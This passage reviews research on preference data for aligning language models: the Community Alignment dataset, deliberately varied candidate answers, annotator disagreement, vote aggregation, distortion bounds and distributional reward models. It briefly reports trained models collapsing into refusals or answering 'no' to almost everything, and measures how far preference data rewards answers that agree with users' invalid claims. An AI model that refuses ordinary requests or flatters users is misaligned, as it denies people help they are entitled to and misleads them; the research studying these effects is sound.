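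The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, national pride and respect for authority, while secular-rational values emphasize reason, evidence and individual choice. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values prioritize economic and physical security and are associated with lower trust and tolerance, while self-expression values prioritize autonomy, diversity and a say in public decisions. One prompt in the study was "Help me talk to my mom." A traditional answer might stress respect for a parent, while a secular-rational one might stress being open about your own needs.

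Zhang and colleagues chose these dimensions as a minimum and don't claim that they cover everything people disagree about. If a preference dataset can't capture two of the broadest known differences in values, it is unlikely to capture subtler ones.

### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India), in samples that matched each country's adult population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions above.

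The researchers scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages centered on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. For everyday requests, people differed far more from others in their own country than the countries differed from one another, which fits the earlier finding that background only weakly predicts what a person wants.

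The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. A GPT-4o judge rated whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The pattern was the same but weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

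Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. They counted a person as a match if that person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. Someone far more secular than any of the models therefore counts as a match, so the 41% doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with the models' answers.

Part of the contrast between scattered people and clustered models also comes from how many answers went into each score. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, because that answer usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side and gave that side an extra option. In the US this removed 61% of choices, so of the roughly 14 relevant prompts each American saw, only five or six choices remained to place that person on two dimensions. With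 so few choices, even people who picked at random among the three other answers would get widely scattered scores. The standard deviation would be 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three choices on a dimension. Each model's score varies less because it averages all the relevant prompts. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way when people, on average, don't.

### Why four independent answers rarely differ

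The usual way to get several answers from a model is to sample them independently, so that none depends on the others. Suppose each answer has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values. The chance that a set of four includes at least one such answer is

1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%

To raise this to 60%, an annotator would need 23 answers to choose from, since 1 − 0.96²² is 59% and 1 − 0.96²³ is 61%. The constant 4% is an illustration, chosen to match the 15% that Zhang and colleagues measured on average across the models, but the true chance varies between prompts and models. If some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer, even 23 answers won't be enough.

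Raising a model's temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random, doesn't solve the problem. Coverage of the four values did not rise steadily with temperature, because different wording can express the same values.

The researchers instead asked a single model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then make each answer different from the ones before it. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because once a set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value.

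GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, and each answer began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested that the user might need a break, another proposed talking through the task, a third warned that chatting might be one more delay, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Choosing among the second four reveals something about how an annotator sees work.

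### How alike are model answers in general?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models give similar answers. They sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the similarity between embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so adding models brings less variety than one might expect.

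Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a tone even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, depending on how the researchers define a different idea, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Models do converge, but the original comparison with unrelated texts made the effect look larger than it is.

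Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. In their sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time used a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The five-country survey provides only a partial human comparison, because it measures what people choose rather than what they would write.

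Preference data may be one cause of the similarity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favor answers that a base model gives high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore still score conventional answers higher, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help. If the trained model then writes the candidates for the next dataset, its annotators will have even less variety to choose from. This isn't inevitable, however, because the same paper finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with either too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

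*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two methods for getting more varied answers from a model. Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several plausible answers along with their probabilities, and DivPO selects rare but good answers for training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested Verbalized Sampling and found that simply asking one model for many answers in a single prompt did about as well.

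But varied text doesn't always contain varied ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request, for example by asking for a metaphor from a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings became much more varied, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. They didn't test whether the answers were good.

### Training on three versions of PRISM

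To test whether varied candidates improve training, Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of candidate answers to the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations. The first set had answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote independently, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had answers that the same Llama model wrote together after being instructed to vary their values.

The GPT-4o judge then simulated an annotator with fixed values, for example by picking the most traditional answer in each set. The researchers repeated this for the other three values. They tried four ways of teaching two Llama models these preferences. The simplest was to put ten examples in the prompt. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The same judge compared each trained model's answers with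 the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

The table shows the average win rate over the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes.

| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Deliberately varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
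| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

With independent answers, most results were close to chance, and using 21 models instead of one helped noticeably only with survival values. Varied answers from one model raised the win rate for every value. Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuning results with varied answers as around 70% to 90%, which fits 17 of the 24 runs. Five of the six lower results were for secular-rational values, which the models already expressed by default, so training could change less.

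Examples in the prompt worked less reliably. They raised the larger model's win rate for self-expression to 86% but lowered the smaller model's win rate for survival values to 43%.

The three versions also differed in other ways. PRISM's original answers are short because its researchers asked for brevity. Many of the GRPO runs with independent answers needed a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, since otherwise the trained models could collapse into refusals or write "no" to almost everything. A stronger penalty leaves less room for improvement. But the DPO runs used the same penalty in all but one setting. In these runs, the smaller model's win rate for traditional values was 49% with independent answers from one model, 56% with those from 21 models, and 81% with varied answers.

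### The same judge labeled the data and scored the results

One objection is that GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged whether training had worked. It also made mistakes. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, its accuracy was 86% for the traditional versus secular-rational dimension and 78% for the other dimension.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their main conclusion doesn't depend on whether the judge understands these values correctly. The same judge supplied all the labels and did the scoring, so the trained models should have learned whatever it prefers. Training still mostly failed when the candidates were alike, even though the conditions were unusually easy, with one perfectly identifiable "annotator" and no disagreement.

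This defends the negative result well, but it is a weaker defense of the gains. A model can win by learning surface features that the judge associates with a value. With ten varied answers as examples in its prompt, the smaller model opened a reply about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later called itself a critical thinker. After supervised fine-tuning on varied answers, it opened with "From a scientific perspective". A judge looking for secular-rational values may reward these phrases even if the advice has hardly changed. People who hold these values would have to compare the trained models' answers to show whether the gains reflect different advice or only different wording.

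Zhang and colleagues call the positive result comparatively weak for a different reason. They tested only two dimensions, so they can't say whether varied candidates would help a model learn other preferences.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The dataset itself contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people living in the same five countries as the survey participants. In each comparison, the annotator chose the best of four answers, which yields three pairs for a method such as DPO, or about 700,000 pairs in total. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English (French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi), compared with 1% in PRISM.

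Annotators compared answers to prepared prompts and then wrote their own prompts, continuing each conversation for two to four turns. They were told to rely only on their personal opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. For 44% of the comparisons, they also explained their choice. One annotator liked an answer because it recognized that every child develops at their own pace, a reason the choice alone would not have shown.

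Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers. In the first turn, three were deliberately varied and the fourth was its default answer, while in later turns all four were varied. The instruction for varied answers also banned openings such as "From Y perspective", which should reduce the kind of labeling seen in the training experiment. However, because the answers all come from one model, they are alike in other ways, such as style and factual knowledge. Researchers can therefore learn little from the dataset about preferences between the writing habits of different models, but they can study these preferences with PRISM.

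In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same four answers and try different ways of combining those opinions. PRISM mostly lacks this overlap because its participants wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment also has more data per person, with a median of 67 comparisons against 19 in PRISM, which is useful for learning individual tastes.

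Recruiting a balanced group was difficult even with paid annotators and target quotas. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Annotators also had to know some English, because they had to read the instructions and write their explanations in it. In the US, only 8% of annotators had no education beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups and marked out a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity. The subset doesn't match on education, so they warn against treating it as fully representative.

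### Would anyone want the varied answers?

A model instructed to express diverse values could write answers that nobody would choose outside an experiment. The five-country survey gives some reason for concern, because participants often chose Llama's default answer, the kind that models already give. They chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

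These figures have more than one explanation. The default answer usually expressed the same values as one of the other three, and it may have been more natural because the model had not been told to express a perspective. Adding the default choices back into the analysis shifted people's scores toward self-expression, but a substantial share in every country remained on the survival side. Scores on the traditional and secular-rational dimension stayed balanced.

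An unpopular answer can still be useful for learning preferences. If Americans choose the default 61% of the time, the other three answers get 13% each on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the default would then beat one of them about 82% of the time in a direct comparison. With p = 0.82, the p(1 − p) term in the earlier formula is 0.15, more than half of the 0.25 for an even match. The formula also gives more weight to pairs that differ more, so a reward model can learn more from an answer that differs from the default and usually loses to it than from a near-copy of the default.

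The average preference can also hide large minorities. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a study of users' choices between answers, found that a user with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. But 42% of users prefer no table, and 46% dislike emoji.

On creative tasks, people may want something unusual. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) asked 16 regular users of AI to judge answers to three tasks. Eleven were willing to use the most divergent answers for at least two of the tasks, and three were willing to use the standard ones. The sample is small, and people who would use an unusual idea for a story may not want unusual career advice.

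The study of personalization also let users reject both answers, whereas the five-country survey asked people to pick a favorite even if none was good enough. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can't select a viewpoint that isn't among the candidates, and that even a varied set will leave some out. In a small study before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered was suitable. Describing an answer takes more effort than choosing one, but it can reveal what is missing from the set.

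### What later studies found in the data

One use of the dataset is to test whether people reward models for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated a user's claims. (The team is also at Meta and includes several people who worked on Community Alignment.)

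| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In Community Alignment, people showed almost no preference for agreement. Many of its pairs contain two equally agreeable answers, which leaves less room for a difference, but even with those pairs excluded, people preferred the more agreeable answer only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other two datasets. The contrast was sharpest when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, where the preference for agreement was +23.4 points in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

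Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative annotators and varied candidate answers may help datasets capture people's objections to a model agreeing when it shouldn't. The comparison can't establish this, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models. For example, someone asked to judge by their values may think harder about a flattering answer than someone casually comparing chatbots.

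Training on varied data doesn't ensure that a model serves everyone equally well. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with DPO on the English part of Community Alignment, then measured how much more probable the model made people's preferred answers than their rejected ones. The gap tended to be smaller for education groups with few annotators. These groups contributed few comparisons, so their poorer results barely affected the overall average.

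## When annotators disagree: filtering, voting or keeping every judgment

Some datasets, such as Community Alignment, contain many people's judgments of the same answers. Most training methods expect one label per pair, so developers have to aggregate the judgments. The simplest options are to drop the pairs people disagree on, use the majority's choice, or train on every judgment. NVIDIA's researchers removed most of the disagreement from HelpSteer2-Preference before training on it. Three of them also coauthored a study of unfiltered judgments, which found that most disagreement came from taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes.

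### How NVIDIA filtered its comparisons

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five annotators judge each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They averaged the three judgments closest to each other and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which even these three judgments spanned more than two points. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they considered these labels too uncertain to train on.

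For example, if four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest judgments are −1, 2 and 3. They span four points, which is too far apart, so the pair is dropped. A pair with judgments of −1, −1 and 1 is dropped too, because the judgments are close enough but their average rounds to zero.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so −3 against 3 counts nine times as much as −1 against 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments, 0.843 after they removed outliers and widely spread pairs, and 0.878 after they removed the near-ties.

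The rules select for agreement, so this rise doesn't show that the remaining annotators were more reliable. If three people judged a pair, it stays in the dataset only if all three preferred the same answer. The only opposite judgments within two points of each other are −1 and 1, and the average of any mix of three of these rounds to zero, which removes the pair. The final kappa therefore reflects only differences in how strongly annotators preferred an answer.

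With more annotators, the rules can hide a dissenting group. Suppose five people give −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1. The three closest judgments are the 1s, so the second answer is labeled slightly better, even though the average of all five is −0.2, which slightly favors the first. Two people clearly preferred the first answer, but the training label is the same as if all five had slightly preferred the second.

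### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets. For HelpSteer2, they used each annotator's separate ratings from 1 to 5 and treated the higher-rated answer as the one that annotator preferred. The other dataset, MultiPref, has 10,000 pairs, each compared by four annotators who could declare a tie.

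A pair of answers counts as divided here if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref were divided. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

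| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

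Length was the most common cause of disagreement. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators also disagreed over an unclear prompt that told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The two answers followed this instruction in different but reasonable ways. One described what such a server does, and the other displayed the program's command prompt and asked what to do next.

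Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements. This is their interpretation of small samples, and the three readers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

### The case for filtering

Some disagreement is annotator error, and a developer who keeps every judgment keeps the errors too. In the table above, 14% and 24% of divided pairs involved faults such as invented facts. An annotator who overlooked an invented fact made a mistake, but another may have noticed it and thought it mattered less than a clear explanation, so even these disagreements aren't all errors.

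Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce annotation errors, such as misread instructions or wrong clicks. But they acknowledge that these errors are hard to tell apart from legitimate differences in judgment.

A developer can remove unreliable annotators without removing unpopular opinions by looking for signs of carelessness that don't depend on whether someone disagreed. In a study described below, Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings.

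Filtering by agreement is easier to defend when one answer is correct, as in mathematics. On matters of taste, it leaves the reward model with little data on the choices users disagree about.

### How voting and filtering exaggerate a majority

Suppose 70% of people prefer a dry answer to a lively one, and a developer has three random annotators judge each of many similar pairs. All three will prefer the dry answer in about 34% of pairs (0.7³) and the lively one in about 3% (0.3³). If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, about 93% of the remaining labels will favor the dry answer. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two answers' scores that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn.

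| Treatment | Pairs kept | Labels favoring the dry answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judgment | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

Filtering makes a preference look almost universal even when 30% of people don't share it. Unanimity among three people is also weak evidence of consensus, because three people chosen at random from an evenly split population would still all agree a quarter of the time.

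A developer can keep every judgment either by training on each vote separately or by training on the share of votes for each answer. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on randomly drawn votes has the same expected loss as training on the shares. They tested both on photographs that many people had labeled. The log loss against the distribution of people's labels was 0.51 with either method and 0.73 with training on the majority vote.

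When they used only five votes per photograph, drawing single votes worked slightly better (a loss of 0.56) than using shares (0.59). Shares based on so few votes are poor estimates. If four annotators split three to one, the standard error of the 75% share is about 22 percentage points.

Keeping every judgment avoids exaggerating the majority, but it works only if the annotators resemble the users. Careless annotators who choose at random also pull each answer's share of the votes toward 50%. An ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by giving two answers similar scores, which is also how it scores them when nobody cares which one they get. Its scores therefore don't distinguish that indifference from a case where half the users strongly prefer one answer and half the other.

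### A majority can prefer the answer with the lower average value

Even a perfect record of every vote can favor the answer people value less on average, because votes don't measure how strongly each person prefers one answer. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 60% of the votes, but its average value is 0.6, compared with 0.94 for B.

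| | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But B is far better on average, because the majority values A only slightly more than B and the minority gets nothing from A.

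*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic case with the same structure. A chatbot helps American students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so a reward model learns to score that information lower. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. The paper calls income a hidden context because it affects the judgments but is missing from the reward model's input.

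A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited data provably ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against all the others. This ranking can differ from majority vote when there are more than two answers. Suppose people compare answers A, B and C, with each pair compared equally often. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so a reward model trained on every judgment ranks B first. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, A beats both other answers and comes first. Without C, both methods would rank A first.

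Borda count ranks answers in the same order as their average value if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. But in general, no method can recover the average value from comparisons alone. In the original example with two answers, suppose the 60% instead value A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. A still wins 60% of comparisons, but it is now better on average, at 0.96 against 0.40. Both cases produce the same comparison data, so no algorithm can use that data to determine which answer is better on average.

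Ratings can solve this problem, because a reward model trained to predict them learns their average. But the average is meaningful only if people use the scale the same way, which PRISM's participants did not. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme opinions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### When mistakes are informative

People don't always choose the answer they value more, and their mistakes can help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

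P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of A − value of B)))

Here β, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, measures how consistently people choose what they value more. With β at 10, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0.9 picks A 73% of the time, while someone who values A at 0 and B at 1 almost always picks B. In the 60–40 example, A then wins only 0.6 × 73% = 44% of comparisons, so B, the better answer on average, wins the vote. A wins a majority only if β is above about 16. People make more mistakes when they care less, so the pattern of mistakes gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

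Gölz and colleagues call the loss from learning without access to people's true values distortion. It is the highest possible average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. Choosing A in the 60–40 example gives a ratio of 0.94 / 0.60 = 1.57. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

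This is 1.3 when β is 2 and about 5 when β is 10, so in the worst case with β at 10, users would get about a fifth of the value they could have had.

For large β, standard RLHF has a distortion at least about twice this minimum, even with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting model. If the policy must stay close to that model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It trains the policy to give a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons.

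These are worst-case guarantees, and the method isn't better in every case. In the three-answer example, where people never make mistakes, Nash learning would always give A, because A beats each of the others, while standard RLHF would choose B.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested how ordinary reward models score pairs of answers that annotators disagree about. On HelpSteer2, they trained a model to predict the annotators' combined ratings. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When they disagreed, the gap was 1.22, rising to 1.34 when each answer had someone who strongly preferred it. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as much for pleasing one side as for pleasing everyone.

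Training on every judgment didn't solve this problem, so the researchers built a distributional reward model, which predicts both the average score for each answer and how much people's scores vary around it. A difference of less than 0.5 between one person's scores for two answers counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Suppose the average scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the scores vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.5, 2% of people prefer B. If both are 1.5, 24% prefer B, half of them strongly. The model can therefore represent disagreement about a pair without changing the average scores.

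They measured how well each model detects strongly divided pairs with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a random divided pair as more disputed than one that annotators agreed on, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

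| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Ordinary, every judgment | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the best ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 AUROC on each dataset. But the ordinary models were slightly worse than chance, and an AUROC of 0.615 is still low. The distributional models are useful for flagging prompts for a person to check, but they can't replace multiple annotators.

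Zhang and colleagues used a model that predicts annotator disagreement to find disputed prompts in WildBench, a benchmark where an AI judge compares models. Of the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between answering and refusing. In all 21, the judge preferred the model that answered. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal will therefore lose points on this benchmark.

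The variance can also make training more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who had proposed an earlier version of this model, used a dataset in which some comparisons concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so in 13%, but it was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

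Such caution makes sense when disagreement is a sign of harm. It also penalizes answers that some people love and others dislike, such as a religious reply to a grieving person.

### Can comparisons reveal the variance?

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a basic problem with training a distributional model on comparisons, which is that different score distributions can predict the same preferences. If two answers' average scores differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, 76% of people prefer the answer with the higher average. The share is also 76% if the difference and both standard deviations are 10, so the comparisons can't show which description is right.

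Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer are enough to fix the scale. One records whether the answer is above a low standard of quality, and the other whether it is above a high one. Suppose we set these standards at scores of 0 and 1. If 90% of people would rate an answer above the low standard and 30% above the high one, its average score is 0.71 and its standard deviation is 0.55. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 1.97, so opinions differ much more.

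The reward models were based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and tested on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table shows accuracy for models trained on two of the datasets. In the last row, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the extra labels.

| Training | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
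| Majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Average and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Average and variance, with extra labels | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Vote shares beat majority vote in three of the four tests, but majority vote was clearly ahead in the fourth. Predicting the variance didn't help without the extra labels. With them, accuracy rose by at least four points on RewardBench, but results on PPE-P were mixed.

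The fourth reward model may have improved because it learned from a stronger model, rather than because it accounts better for human disagreement. It was the only one of the four to receive DeepSeek's quality labels. Those labels also record one AI judge's view of each answer, whereas the proof is about the share of people who would place an answer above each standard. To test the idea directly, researchers would need several people to label each answer.

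### Protecting the worst-off group or serving groups separately

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can also choose the answer that is best for the worst-off group, or give each group its own answer. Xu and colleagues describe the first option as the aim of a method called MaxMin-RLHF. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three further goals for a single model: presenting a range of reasonable answers, adopting a particular perspective on request, or matching the distribution of views in a population. The table compares the options that lead to a definite choice in the 60–40 example.

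| Rule | Answer given | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of comparisons | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest average rating | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Best for the worst-off group | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Match the population's choices | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Separate answer for each group | Each group's favorite | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

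Matching the population is useful for showing what people think, but here it satisfies them less than always giving B.

Protecting the worst-off group works well in this example, but it can let a very small group decide for everyone. Suppose 99% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.5, while 1% value A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. The rule chooses B because the worst-off group then gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, but the average value falls from 0.99 to 0.50. Like averaging, the rule also assumes that values are comparable between groups.

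Giving each group its own answer avoids the conflict if group membership predicts what people prefer. But groups overlap, and a person who belongs to several still gets only one answer. A developer could train a separate policy for every combination of groups, but ten groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with little data.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead train one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. They prove that, with enough data, it matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the value of its best single option, rather than 78%.

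This method requires information about each user's groups in both training and use. For the same precision, a group that makes up 1% of users requires ten times as many comparisons overall as one that makes up 10%. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single policy. This is a concern because Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics added little to predictions of people's judgments.

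A personal model for each user avoids relying on groups, but it assumes that past choices predict future ones. It also needs enough judgments from that person, so it can't help a new user until it has some evidence of what they like.

### A direct test with human ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of handling disagreement on the same human data. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. Many of the answers were offensive because an uncensored language model wrote them. Participants used a five-point scale to rate each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

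Each answer had about three raters, who gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the results. The table shows the average change in toxicity from before training, with larger reductions being better.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
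|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote and about six times as much as requiring unanimity. Part of this advantage comes from having more data, since only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings and keeping every rating provided three times as many labels as combining them. But averaging the ratings also did much better than taking a majority vote or using a single rating, even though all three methods give each answer one label. An average can reflect a dissenting rating that a majority vote ignores.

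The rating scale mattered less. The reduction fell from 0.242 to 0.225 when the researchers merged the five levels into three, and to 0.198 when they merged them into two and left out neutral ratings. Leaving those ratings out may explain some of the drop with two levels.

They also trained models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. That difference is a little over 40% of the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

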